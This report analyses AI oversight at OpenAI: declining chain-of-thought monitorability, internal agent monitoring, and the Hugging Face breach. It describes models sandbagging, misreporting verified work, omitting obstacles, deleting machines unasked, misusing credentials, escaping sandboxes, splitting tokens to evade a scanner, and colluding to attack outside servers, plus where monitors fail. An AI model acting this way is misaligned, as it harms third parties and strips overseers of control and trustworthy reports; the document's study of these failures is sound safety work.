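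On the dangerous-knowledge test, a specialised monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly 100% of Sol's sandbagging, even when Sol was instructed to avoid detection. OpenAI's general working monitor caught close to none of it, although it had access to the same reasoning and more. Sol's reasoning therefore contained evidence that the general monitor missed and a better monitor could catch. The specialised monitor also failed on Astra, and OpenAI acknowledges that it would probably be unable to catch covert sandbagging reliably.

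Merely mentioning a monitor had an effect in the planted-target test but not in the dangerous-knowledge test. In the planted-target test, Astra wrote much less, and some attacks at the highest reasoning settings involved no written reasoning. Longer reasoning is easier to monitor, but operators can't count on getting long reasoning by choosing a high setting.

These tests show what Astra can do when told to misbehave, not how often it would do so unprompted. OpenAI had to order the attack because Astra seldom attempted it otherwise. In the company's simulations of everyday coding work, the monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. The same result could occur if both models misbehaved equally but the monitor caught Astra only half as often. That seems unlikely for conspicuous actions but is harder to rule out for subtle ones.

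### How far the need to reason still protects

OpenAI also tested for evasion in which a model hides the reasoning it needs inside unrelated text. It gave Astra secret maths problems to solve during software tasks, hard enough to require written reasoning. A monitor with a full view detected this every time. OpenAI suggests that evasion may therefore be a risk mainly for misconduct that needs no chain of thought.

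That conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence. The monitor had instructions to look for irrelevant maths, which is unusually easy to recognise in a software project. Bürger and colleagues' distinction between needing to reason and needing to reason about the monitored property also applies here. For example, a model could work out in writing how a program functions, then misuse that knowledge in a step too simple to require reasoning.

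Models can also do more tasks without written reasoning than before. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Astra competition maths problems and made it answer immediately. AISI reported the result as a time horizon, which is how long a person would take on problems the model solves half the time. Astra's time horizon was 30.9 minutes, more than eight times Sol's 3.6 minutes. In AISI's own test of controllability, Astra complied 93% of the time and Sol 48%, though Astra's control still weakened considerably as its reasoning got longer.

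AISI's staff could generally understand Astra's reasoning, but it was more compressed than that of earlier models and contained more phrases with no clear meaning. The staff expected some of these phrases to make sense with more context. There was preliminary evidence that the reasoning became harder to read in the later turns of long tasks.

AISI did not test whether Astra could evade a monitor and made no claim about its overall monitorability. It ran out of time for tests in which the model acts as an agent, which matter most for sabotage. Astra may also have seen some of the maths problems in training, which would inflate the 30.9-minute figure. Even half that figure would be more than four times Sol's.

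### Why the signal weakened

OpenAI says it is still investigating the cause. It is fairly confident that it applied no significant direct pressure to Astra's reasoning, the practice that had taught an earlier model to stop stating its plans. It is also quite confident that changes in the network's design don't explain the rise in controllability. Its main clue is that controllability increased along with the ability to do tasks without written reasoning. In public comments, OpenAI staff attributed the decline mostly to a jump in general intelligence.

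Critics doubt that capability alone explains such a large change, because earlier models also became more capable with much smaller losses. The effect of reinforcement learning also seems to have reversed. It reduced controllability in the March study, but Astra's controllability increased during training. The pattern may change once a model is capable enough, or something about OpenAI's training may have changed.

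The alternative that attracted most attention is recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer. The network passes each token through some of its layers several times before writing anything, which allows more reasoning steps without text. Press reports said Astra uses this technique, but Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the depth of computation in its current models was within a factor of two of that in GPT-4, a model from 2023.

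If that is right, Astra is far from being able to reason privately without limit. But a modest increase in depth could still matter, because it would let the model do some tasks that had been slightly too long. OpenAI's main clue doesn't settle the question either, because extra depth and greater general ability should both improve performance without written reasoning. Comparing two models that differ only in the loops would provide much better evidence than a correlation across a few generations.

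Other explanations don't involve the architecture. Drori and colleagues found that training on outputs can change a model's reasoning even if no grader reads that reasoning. Pachocki pointed out that models now mix reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools, and that developers have to supervise many of those messages. This makes it harder to separate text that training shapes from text that it leaves alone. Recent training data may also contain more descriptions of how companies monitor chains of thought. No one has publicly tested any of these explanations on Astra, and several could be true at once.

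The cause of the decline affects what developers should do next. A company can reverse a design choice or repair a training process. But if the decline comes from capability itself, each stronger model is likely to be harder to monitor unless someone finds a way to counteract the effect. Transformer, an AI news publication, quotes OpenAI's Tomek Korbak as "deeply worried" by the trend.

### GPT-6.2 and the need to test again

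The trend continued in November 2026, when OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Monitors with access to both reasoning and actions could still catch the sabotage and escape attempts tested. The new model behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested.

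Results from an old model can give a developer false confidence about a new one, because the absence of an alarm looks the same whether the monitor's recall is high or low. Suppose that a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model sandbagged a safety test, and that a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate raises no alarm. If the monitor's recall is 99%, roughly what the specialised monitor achieved on Sol, the probability of sandbagging falls to about 0.1%. If its recall is 11%, the upper limit for Astra when told to avoid detection, the probability falls only to about 9%.

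A monitor therefore needs a new test for each model it is used on, even if the monitor hasn't changed. The results for Astra suggest what the test should cover. It should use the reasoning settings that customers and staff will use, since a model may be easy to monitor at one setting and difficult at another. It should report separate results for monitors that read only the reasoning, only the actions, or both. It should also include runs in which the model has information about the monitor and runs in which it has instructions to evade the monitor. A new version of the monitor or substantial further training of the model would also require another test.

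The test itself can be misleading. When OpenAI asked Astra to make itself more or less monitorable while working on the impossible coding tasks, Astra could lower its score but not raise it. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model that recognised a test could reason as usual there and reveal less elsewhere. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. A developer can reduce this problem by basing tests on real work, but then it is harder to know which sessions contain misconduct.

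### Publishing the results

Outsiders know about Astra's decline mainly because OpenAI chose to report it. Davies and Bearman propose that developers disclose five indicators with every major model. They chose the five from 21 candidates, partly based on how informative each would be and how easily outsiders could check it.

| Indicator | What it would track | Evidence for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
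| Outside access to raw reasoning, with details of the architecture | Whether the model still needs to reason in writing | Two organisations had brief access; the architecture remains partly unconfirmed |
| Naturalness | How easily a person can follow the text | Compressed, but generally understandable to AISI |
| Faithfulness | Whether the text matches the computation | Only partial, from the intervention tests |
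| Detection | How much harmful behaviour escapes the monitor | Almost none in the sabotage test with a full view, most of it in sandbagging |
| Uplift | How much reasoning adds to actions alone | Still substantial, but smaller than for Sol |

Davies and Bearman examined what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish and found that no company covered all five indicators. But each indicator had been reported by at least one company, so none seems impossible to provide. Anthropic has also raised concerns about its Mythos-class models, and Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging" to monitor than its earlier models, though still legible and informative.

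The proposal lets each company choose its own tests, on the grounds that companies should be free to adopt better methods and that a fixed test would be easier to game. But this means readers can't compare one company's detection rate with another's, and a company could pick a flattering test. Outside researchers have found problems in OpenAI's suite, which makes it hard to argue for freezing that suite as a standard. A compromise would be to require each company to run its new test on its previous model as well, as OpenAI did with Sol. This would show whether a company's models were getting harder to monitor, though it wouldn't make results comparable between companies.

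Access to raw reasoning is harder to arrange, because competitors could use it to train their own models. Without it, nobody outside the companies can check the other indicators properly. Apollo couldn't compare Astra's awareness of testing with Sol's because it never had access to Sol's chains of thought. AISI planned to rely on summaries of Astra's reasoning in its cyber evaluations, but up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated tasks. Davies and Bearman recommend repeating their audit with evaluators who work inside the companies, or with an independent verification body.

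Disclosure may not be enough to preserve the signal. The hope was that publicity would make a decline damage a company's reputation. GPT-6.2 Astra did attract considerable criticism, but OpenAI had released it knowing about the decline. In the system card published with the model, OpenAI said it would not accept further losses "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are aligned. It hasn't given a figure for that limit, so nobody outside the company can tell how close Astra came to it.

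## Watching coding agents at work inside OpenAI

Most of the evidence about Astra came from staged tests, in which OpenAI knew what the monitor should find. The company also monitors the coding agents its staff use for real work, where nobody knows in advance what there is to find. In March 2026 it described a system that had been reading those agents' sessions for five months. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports the main figures. The system escalated suspicious sessions to people but couldn't stop an agent itself.

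Agents inside an AI company are a sensitive case because they can use some company systems, read the documentation and code for their own safeguards, and sometimes try to change those safeguards.

### From a finished session to a human reviewer

The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking with instructions to look for behaviour that conflicted with the user's intent or with company security rules. It received the whole session, including all messages, the agent's chain of thought, and every tool call and its output. It assigned a category and a severity level within 30 minutes of the session's end. Two OpenAI teams, Safety Oversight and Security Incident Response and Investigation, reviewed the cases it escalated. Staff saw only sessions that looked problematic, which limited how much of their colleagues' work they read.

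OpenAI's later safety reports use a severity scale from 0 to 4, and people mainly review levels 3 and 4. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) defines level 3 as misaligned behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to. Examples include deleting cloud data without asking, disabling a monitoring system, and uploading sensitive files to an unapproved service. Level 4 applies only if the behaviour seems to be part of a broader misaligned plan. The definitions have changed somewhat between reports, so a "moderate" alert in March may not correspond exactly to level 3 in July.

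The monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, also worked as a coding agent, so it sometimes monitored a copy of itself. The two could share blind spots, or the monitor could cooperate with the agent. An OpenAI researcher acknowledged this concern and said that other monitors, including older models, also read each session.

### Five months of alerts

OpenAI said the monitor had reviewed tens of millions of sessions. No real session triggered the highest severity level. About 1,000 triggered a moderate alert, and many of those came from red-teaming, in which staff deliberately provoke bad behaviour. The monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported separately, and others that might have gone unnoticed. It covered more than 99.9% of traffic, and the rest came mostly from unusual or local setups.

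If the total was 20 million sessions, the monitor raised one moderate alert per 20,000 sessions, or about seven a day. Reviewing them all at ten minutes each would take about 170 hours over the five months. OpenAI could probably have set a lower threshold and reviewed at least a random selection of the milder cases. As many as 20,000 sessions could have gone unmonitored, and agents in unusual setups may also meet unusual obstacles.

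All these figures come from OpenAI, which built the monitor, defined the severity levels and judged the alerts. The reported totals don't show how many of the 1,000 alerts were real violations in ordinary work, so outsiders can't calculate what share of alerts was correct.

### Eager agents and unclear permission

The agents' most common fault was working around restrictions to finish a task. In one case, an agent received an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways past it. It disguised suspicious content and assembled a payload in small steps so that no single step looked obviously wrong, but eventually switched to a method that respected the restriction. OpenAI found that its own instructions to the agent had encouraged this behaviour. Rewriting the instructions made similar incidents rarer but didn't eliminate them.

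Other agents encoded commands to get past monitors, called other copies of themselves to escape a restriction, or tried to upload files to the public internet. After hundreds of automated messages asking for the time, one agent responded with instructions to delete the folder that holds a user's login keys. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attempt to manipulate the user. The instructions were still dangerous because another program might have carried them out. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of motives beyond the task, such as self-preservation.

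Whether an action is a violation often depends on what the user has authorised. In an example from OpenAI, a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers running on shared hardware). When Sol couldn't find them where it was looking, it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work might have been lost. A monitor would have needed the names in the original request to recognise the mistake, because the deletion commands alone would have seemed consistent with what the user had asked for.

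In another case, a user asked Sol to keep a data-processing job running. The job couldn't read its cloud files, so Sol searched hidden stores of login credentials, copied some to another machine and restarted the job. The same steps would have been permitted if the user had told Sol to use those credentials. In a third case, Sol wrote in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation, although the script had just inserted the expected answer. According to the monitor's summary, Sol knew the claim was false. A reviewer who couldn't see Sol's reasoning might have taken the claim for an honest mistake.

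OpenAI says such models tend to assume they may do anything the user hasn't explicitly and unambiguously forbidden. Many cases therefore depend on what the user would have wanted but didn't say. The monitor has to infer this from the conversation, because even a perfect record of the commands wouldn't show it.

### Why nobody knows the recall

Recall depends on how many violations the monitor missed as well as how many it flagged. Reviewers can count the flagged ones by checking the alerts, but they have no list of the missed ones. If the monitor read 20 million sessions and correctly flagged 500 violations, its recall could be excellent or terrible, depending on how many it missed.

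| Violations among unflagged sessions | Total missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 20 | 96% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 200 | 71% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% |

The alerts would look the same in all three cases. If one unflagged session in 100,000 contained a violation, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 randomly chosen unflagged sessions for a 95% chance of finding one. At ten minutes each, that would take 50,000 hours, and the reviewers would also have to recognise a violation that the monitor had missed.

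The employees' reports offer another way to estimate the monitor's recall. If employees were equally likely to report violations that the monitor caught and ones that it missed, the share of reported violations that it had also flagged would be a fair estimate. That share was 100%, but the figures don't include the number of reports. With ten reports, a monitor with a recall of only 74% would still flag all of them about 5% of the time. With 100 reports, a monitor with 97% recall would do so about as often. Employees are also more likely to notice conspicuous incidents, such as missing files, which are probably easier for a monitor to catch too. That would make the estimate too high however many reports there were.

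OpenAI said in March that it couldn't confidently measure how often its monitor missed violations in open-ended real work without more targeted tests and red-teaming. The monitor had a perfect score on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI noted that the test was easier than real use in several ways.

In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported more tests, using an improved monitor.

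| Test material | Recall |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's code sabotage test | 100% |
| BashArena, another sabotage test | 99.1% |
| 21 real sessions that staff had labelled level 3 | 97.6% rated level 3 or higher |
| 63 real sessions on the borderline of level 3 | 69% rated level 3 or higher; 98.2% rated level 2 or higher |

The 97.6% recall is uncertain because it is based on only 21 sessions. The monitor classified each session ten times and made about five errors in 210 attempts. It could, for example, have missed one session half the time and always caught the other 20. Repeating the classification shows how consistent the monitor is on those sessions but adds no new kinds of violation. Even a monitor that caught all 21 could have a true recall as low as 87% on similar cases, at 95% confidence. If an earlier version of the monitor had helped to find the 21 sessions, they would also underrepresent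 the violations that such monitors miss.

OpenAI also tested how the monitor would handle a kind of misconduct that nobody had thought to describe. It removed all or nearly all of the description of a known category from the monitor's instructions, then had the monitor reclassify examples of it. The monitor still rated 95% of the level 3 cases at level 2 or higher, but rated fewer than half of them at level 3. Since people mainly read cases at levels 3 and 4, most of these would have gone unread even though the monitor had detected something wrong. OpenAI said it was developing further stages to move unusual cases up from levels 1 and 2.

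Those lower levels could also help with estimating recall. Suppose the monitor rated 100,000 sessions 1 or 2, and reviewers read a random 1,000 of them and found three serious violations. They could then estimate that the whole group contains about 300. Reviewers find far more violations per session this way than by reading ordinary sessions, but the estimate leaves out any violations that the monitor rated 0.

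*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) suggests a similar correction for rare failures, in which researchers oversample risky cases and then adjust for the oversampling. The paper's own method takes the beginning of a real conversation and has a new model write the next turn. For coding agents, it used about 120,000 internal sessions, and another model simulated tool responses so that the new model couldn't damage live systems. A failure that occurs in one in 10 million conversations would have only about a 1% chance of appearing in a sample of 120,000.

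Simulation also still requires a reliable monitor, because a model has to grade the simulated behaviour. Williams and colleagues warn that detecting deception often depends on the monitored model's reasoning openly revealing its intent. If the monitor misses the same kind of violation in real and simulated sessions, the two measured violation rates can agree closely and both be too low.

### The model that kept trying

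On 20 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that it had paused internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. About two months earlier, it had announced that this model had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture in geometry. Staff were using the model under monitoring and with limited access when they saw failures that pre-deployment tests hadn't revealed.

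One failure occurred during a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI's model found a better training method. It had been told to post the results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions asked for a submission on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model was running in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have blocked access to outside sites. It spent an hour looking for a vulnerability in the sandbox, found one, and published the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

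In the second case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem from the computers that ran the evaluation. A scanner blocked the first attempt because it included an authentication token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model then split the token into two pieces, disguised them, and rejoined them while the program was running. It wrote in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

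The scanner looked for a complete token in each piece of text, and neither piece contained one. Making it more sensitive wouldn't have helped much, because a scanner that flagged disguised fragments would probably also flag a lot of ordinary code. But there are few innocent explanations for an agent that is blocked, then splits the token, disguises the pieces and tries again.

Weak signs of unsafe behaviour can add up. Suppose that one session in 1,000 involves an attempt to get around a safeguard, and that each of five steps is three times as common in those sessions as in others. Seeing one such step raises the probability of an attempt from 0.1% to only 0.3%. If the steps are independent within each kind of session, seeing all five multiplies the odds by 3⁵, or 243, and raises the probability to about 20%. Real steps are rarely independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower,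 but a monitor that keeps no record of earlier steps can't combine the evidence from them.

The March system already judged whole sessions, and it caught a similar trick in the "Access is denied" case, but it reviewed sessions only after they ended. OpenAI says long-running models may act for hours, days or weeks. If an agent broke a rule in the first hour of a three-day session, a review 30 minutes after the session ended would come almost three days after the violation.

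### A monitor that can pause the work

Before restoring access, OpenAI added a monitor that reads the entire session so far while the agent is still working. It checks for signs that the agent is bypassing a safety boundary or a restriction set by the user. If it finds them, it can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews the work and can let it continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also gave users better tools for inspecting long sessions and built new tests from the incidents. It trained the model to retain its instructions for longer, because its models had become worse at retaining them as sessions went on.

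To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal tasks on which the model had previously misbehaved. OpenAI reported, without giving counts, that the safeguards caught "considerably more misaligned actions" and that those they missed were all of low severity. The replays couldn't reproduce the earlier events exactly, because the model might act differently and OpenAI had rebuilt the environments imperfectly.

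Three of the misses show how much depends on the severity rating. In one, the model started a second coding agent with an unnecessary setting that lets the agent act without asking for approval. In another, it noticed that a computing resource had disappeared and logged in to other machines belonging to its user. It also tried, for no good reason, to log in to other employees' machines, but failed. In the third, it ran a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on that machine, but the command timed out.

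The last two attempts caused little harm partly because they failed. Rating attempts by their outcome is reasonable for deciding how urgently to respond, but it can understate what the model might do next time. Many users would object strongly to an agent trying to enter their colleagues' machines, and such an objection is close to the definition of level 3 that OpenAI had published earlier that month.

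OpenAI also said that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since restoring access. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, praised the company for pausing the model and publishing the incidents, but pointed out that the record would not include any escape that nobody noticed. In both published cases, the model made its actions easy to see, by posting in public or by explaining them to the user. Mowshowitz accepts monitoring as an additional defence, but not as a lasting solution for models that keep looking for ways out. More capable models, he argues, should find more ways out.

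### Reviewing afterwards or interrupting

Reviewing a session afterwards helps repair damage and correct instructions, as OpenAI did after the "Access is denied" case, but it can't always reverse what the agent has done. OpenAI quickly closed the model's GitHub submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. Publishing a training trick did little harm, but if the model had uploaded a password or private data, a quick response would also have come too late.

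| Result | Review after the session | Pause during the session |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | Uses some of a reviewer's time | Stops legitimate work until someone responds |
| Correct alarm | Allows repair, but the agent has already finished | Can prevent the remaining steps |
| Missed violation | Damage may go unrepaired | The agent continues and may do more damage |

Pausing an agent is worthwhile when the harm this is likely to prevent outweighs the disruption to innocent work. A pause can prevent only the harm that the remaining steps would do, so the evidence needs to be stronger if most of the damage has already happened. An operator could set a low threshold for pausing just before an agent deletes data or sends it outside the company, and a higher one while it edits a file that is easy to restore.

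A long session gives the monitor more chances to raise a false alarm, and a needless pause at six in the evening may last until nine the next morning. OpenAI described its first version as deliberately conservative and said it had since reduced unnecessary interruptions without weakening the safeguards. It published neither a false-alarm rate nor a detection rate, so outsiders can't check whether it achieved both.

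Frequent checks also use a lot of computing power if the monitor rereads the session each time. In a 500-action session, a monitor that reread everything after each action would read 125,250 actions in total, about 250 times as many as in one final review. Checking after every 50 actions would reduce the total to 2,750, but the agent would take 50 actions between checks. OpenAI hasn't said how often its monitor checks a session. Storing earlier computations can save some of the work, as can using a probe to decide when a full check is necessary. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges a "significant compute cost" in extending misalignment monitoring to all of Astra's tool use by outside customers.

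It also matters who receives the alert. In the March system, specialist teams reviewed the escalated cases, while the July monitor alerted the user. Users know what they meant to authorise, which is often the main question, and they can resolve a false alarm quickly. But they also want the task finished, may not understand a security risk, and may get used to clicking "continue" if most alarms are false. For Astra, OpenAI's monitoring pages people who can stop the work. This is part of the controls OpenAI strengthened after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

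## The Hugging Face breach and the alarm system built after it

The Hugging Face breach began in tests that OpenAI's misalignment monitors did not cover. In July 2026, OpenAI was running several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. The agents were meant to work separately in sandboxes without internet access. They escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published on 26 August 2026, gives a timeline and excerpts from the agents' reasoning. METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation the same day.

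### Evaluations without a monitor

Each ExploitGym task asks an agent to attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. Some tasks may have no known solution, and before the incident OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Most of the trouble came from IM1, a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and from agents that used a very large amount of reasoning on a task.

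The sandboxes could reach one shared service, a server called Artifactory that supplied software packages. Agents used it as a message board, leaving files, and later directory names, for other agents to read. They also exploited flaws in the server to make it send internet requests for them. During the incident, 93% of the tasks they discussed on the board were among the 198 that no model had solved.

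OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on these evaluations to measure what the models could do. Its chain-of-thought monitors already covered many frontier training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, which the March 2026 monitor reviewed, but nobody had turned them on for these evaluations. A monitor misses every violation in traffic it doesn't receive, so if it catches 95% of the violations it reads but a third of all violations happen elsewhere, its recall across the company is only 63%.

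Other protections were missing. OpenAI later found that running a model with the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also ran auto-review, in which another model checks an agent's actions and can block them, on a set of transcripts from the incident. It would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

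### What the agents wrote

The agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One wrote, "We’re attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope". It called this arguably unauthorised and risky, then weighed that against the goal of finding a solution. Another observed that its task had begun as an exploit challenge and turned into work for the "swarm".

Statements like these matter more in a hacking test than elsewhere. Breaking into software was the assigned task, so a monitor that looked only for exploits would have raised an alarm on almost every honest attempt. The reasoning showed which attacks had gone beyond the assigned target. It also explained why many agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days even though they already had the right flag. They had read online that the grader would also check how they found it, although OpenAI's version did not.

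Some agents refused to take part. One wrote that others on the board were taking over Hugging Face machines and called this "clearly unethical". A monitor that flagged this agent would have given a useful alarm to a team deciding whether to stop an evaluation, because the incident was real. A test that scores each transcript separately would count the alarm as false, because this agent had refused to join in.

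A refusal could also be short-lived. One agent reasoned that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first agent took this as authorisation and continued. A monitor that read the transcript just before that message could reasonably have concluded that nothing was wrong.

### Warnings that came before the breach

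OpenAI had signs of trouble before July, even without its misalignment monitors. The table combines OpenAI's account with Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know of the board or grasp its importance |
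| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to agents using the board to move through the network | On-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity crashed Artifactory | Staff removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the server and resumed the evaluations |
| 19 July | A security alert flagged unusual use of Artifactory credentials | Staff began stopping the evaluations |

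Rebuilding the server accidentally wiped the message board, but the agents had made a new one by 8 July. They first ran commands on Hugging Face's machines on 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. The alert that led OpenAI to act came three days later, and on 20 July OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents.

In June, the tool correctly raised an alert. People investigated and found the real cause, but judged it harmless enough to leave alone. Better recall would not have changed that decision, though a monitor that quoted the agents' reasoning might have.

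An earlier sign may have been visible during training. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to IM1 and found that agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and grading code, inspected network settings, and passed data to one another without permission. But before this review, OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to improve the monitor's recall for these particular behaviours, so the monitors it had in June might not have shown the same rise.

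### Probes, reviewers and investigators

OpenAI described its rebuilt system on 29 October. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four layers, numbered 0 to 3, and people respond after layer 3. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* explains in detail how the layers work.

Activation probes screen the traffic first. OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible, even though this causes many false alarms. As with the probes in Claude, an alarm at this stage only sends the case to a stronger monitor.

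A language model then reviews the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool calls. It has the context the agent had when it acted, so it can judge whether the agent had permission. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, the model looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations.

If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent reconstructs the case. It can read the flagged agent's whole history, look up the purpose of an evaluation, and run code in isolation to examine the evidence. That would help with ExploitGym, where the same command could be legitimate against one machine and criminal against another. OpenAI uses security investigators to look for incidents that someone may need to stop, such as a sandbox escape, and alignment investigators to look for behaviour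 worth studying.

On sensitive workloads, an automated investigation also compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person. This comparison is probably the most valuable check for an escape, because two language models reading the same transcript may make the same mistake, while a log of outgoing connections doesn't depend on what the agent wrote or how a model interprets it. Suppose one in 20 of the cases reaching this stage is a real escape, and the logs show a suspicious connection in 90% of real escapes and 1% of the others. Finding such a connection would then raise the probability of an escape from 5% to about 83%. The logs are less helpful if the agent has gained enough access to change them, or if the misconduct involves no network traffic.

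Every extra stage can also discard real cases. If the reviewer, the investigator and the log check each forward 95% of the real cases they receive, about 86% of the real cases entering the review will reach a person.

Most of this monitoring still depends on what agents write, and chain-of-thought monitorability has fallen in recent models. *astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's warning that it would soon have much less confidence in its current monitoring if such declines continue. IM1's agents made little effort to disguise their reasoning, so the incident was a favourable case for a system that reads it.

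When a monitor flags an attempt during training, OpenAI neither lowers the attempt's score nor removes it from the training data, a precaution based on the company's earlier experiments on reward hacking. A successful cheat therefore keeps earning reward until someone fixes the task or stops the run. In a December 2026 post, OpenAI says it tracks flags throughout training and uses them in deciding whether to continue, change or pause a run.

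The system covers every reinforcement learning run, evaluation and tool-using deployment inside the company for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It also covers all internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and most work with models that the company judges more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. This coverage closes the particular gap that the July agents got through.

A modified version of the alarm system monitors outside customers' use of tools with models above OpenAI's critical threshold for cyber capability. It can pause a conversation, and business customers can receive automatic alerts, but it doesn't routinely send cases to OpenAI's staff. It covers requests with tools through one of OpenAI's programming interfaces, but not through an older one. It can also have less context when OpenAI has promised not to retain a customer's data.

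### What the random 5% measures

OpenAI also sends the model reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes don't flag, which gives an estimate of what they miss. Diario TI reports that the company is still assessing whether the probes can detect forms of misalignment it hasn't seen before.

Imagine that the probes score 1,000,000 exchanges and flag 100,000, among which the later layers confirm 320 violations. The sample then contains 45,000 of the remaining 900,000. If the later layers confirm four violations in the sample, the best estimate for all the unflagged traffic is

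4 / 0.05 = 80 missed violations

The probes' estimated recall is therefore 320 / (320 + 80), or 80%. The estimate is rough because it rests on only four cases. The 95% confidence interval for the number of missed violations is about 22 to 205, which puts recall between 61% and 94%. OpenAI could narrow the range by taking a larger sample or collecting results for longer.

The calculation includes only violations that the later layers recognise. If the reviewer missed half of all violations, whether or not the probes had flagged them, the estimate would still be 80%, but the whole system would catch only about 40%. The sample can show whether the probes miss many violations but not whether the reviewer does, so the difficulty OpenAI had in measuring its March monitor's recall remains.

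The sample is unlikely to catch a single bad act, which has a one in 20 chance of being drawn, but it is much more likely to catch misconduct repeated across many exchanges. If 60 unflagged exchanges all contain the same sort of misconduct, the chance that at least one is drawn is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. Sampling would very likely catch an incident like the one in July, when many agents posted to the same board for days, if the reviewer could recognise it.

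The drawback is more work for the reviewer. In the example, the probes flag 10% of the traffic and the sample adds another 4.5%, so the reviewer's load grows by almost half.

Frontier training runs and internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go straight to the model reviewer. NDTV Profit attributes this to the "sensitivity of the probes". Sensitivity is another word for recall, so this may mean that OpenAI doesn't trust the probes to catch enough where a miss would be most serious. Whatever the reason, a missed detection by a probe can't keep a violation in this traffic from being reviewed, but OpenAI has to run a language model on all of it.

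In these two settings, the reviewer checks an agent's work at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises earlier work to make room for more. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes, which would limit how much a long-running agent could do between reviews.

### Who gets the alert, and when the work must stop

In August, OpenAI connected its chain-of-thought monitors to alerts that page researchers and security engineers. It also wrote clearer rules about when to escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes of being paged that the alarm is false.

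The new rule requires a pause when people are unsure about an alert, and even when a genuine alert looks harmless, because the only ground for continuing is that the alarm is false. In June, the evaluation continued because on-call staff saw no need to stop it. That alert was genuine, so the new rule would have required a pause if OpenAI had put it in the most severe class.

Pausing agents whenever there is doubt will stop a lot of innocent work if severe false alarms are common. That seems acceptable when an agent may be attacking other companies' servers, but not when it may have read a file it didn't need, which is a good reason to reserve the rule for the worst alerts.

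By late October, the highest-priority alerts usually reached the security and training teams within 15 minutes. If the teams took another 30 minutes to investigate, a run could continue for 45 minutes after the behaviour that set off the alarm, whereas the agent that received the "GO" message had six minutes.

Because of false alarms, OpenAI also does not page people around the clock for every kind of work. The table combines Diario TI's account of paging with NDTV Profit's account of the probes.

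| Traffic | First check | When an alert can page someone |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier training runs | Model reviewer | At any hour |
| Internal Codex use | Model reviewer | Paging switched off |
| Other monitored work | Probes | Working hours |

OpenAI says it is working on a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. In August, it said it eventually aims for fully automatic shutdown in severe cases. Until the safeguard exists, someone has to be there to pause the activity.

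### Replaying a known incident

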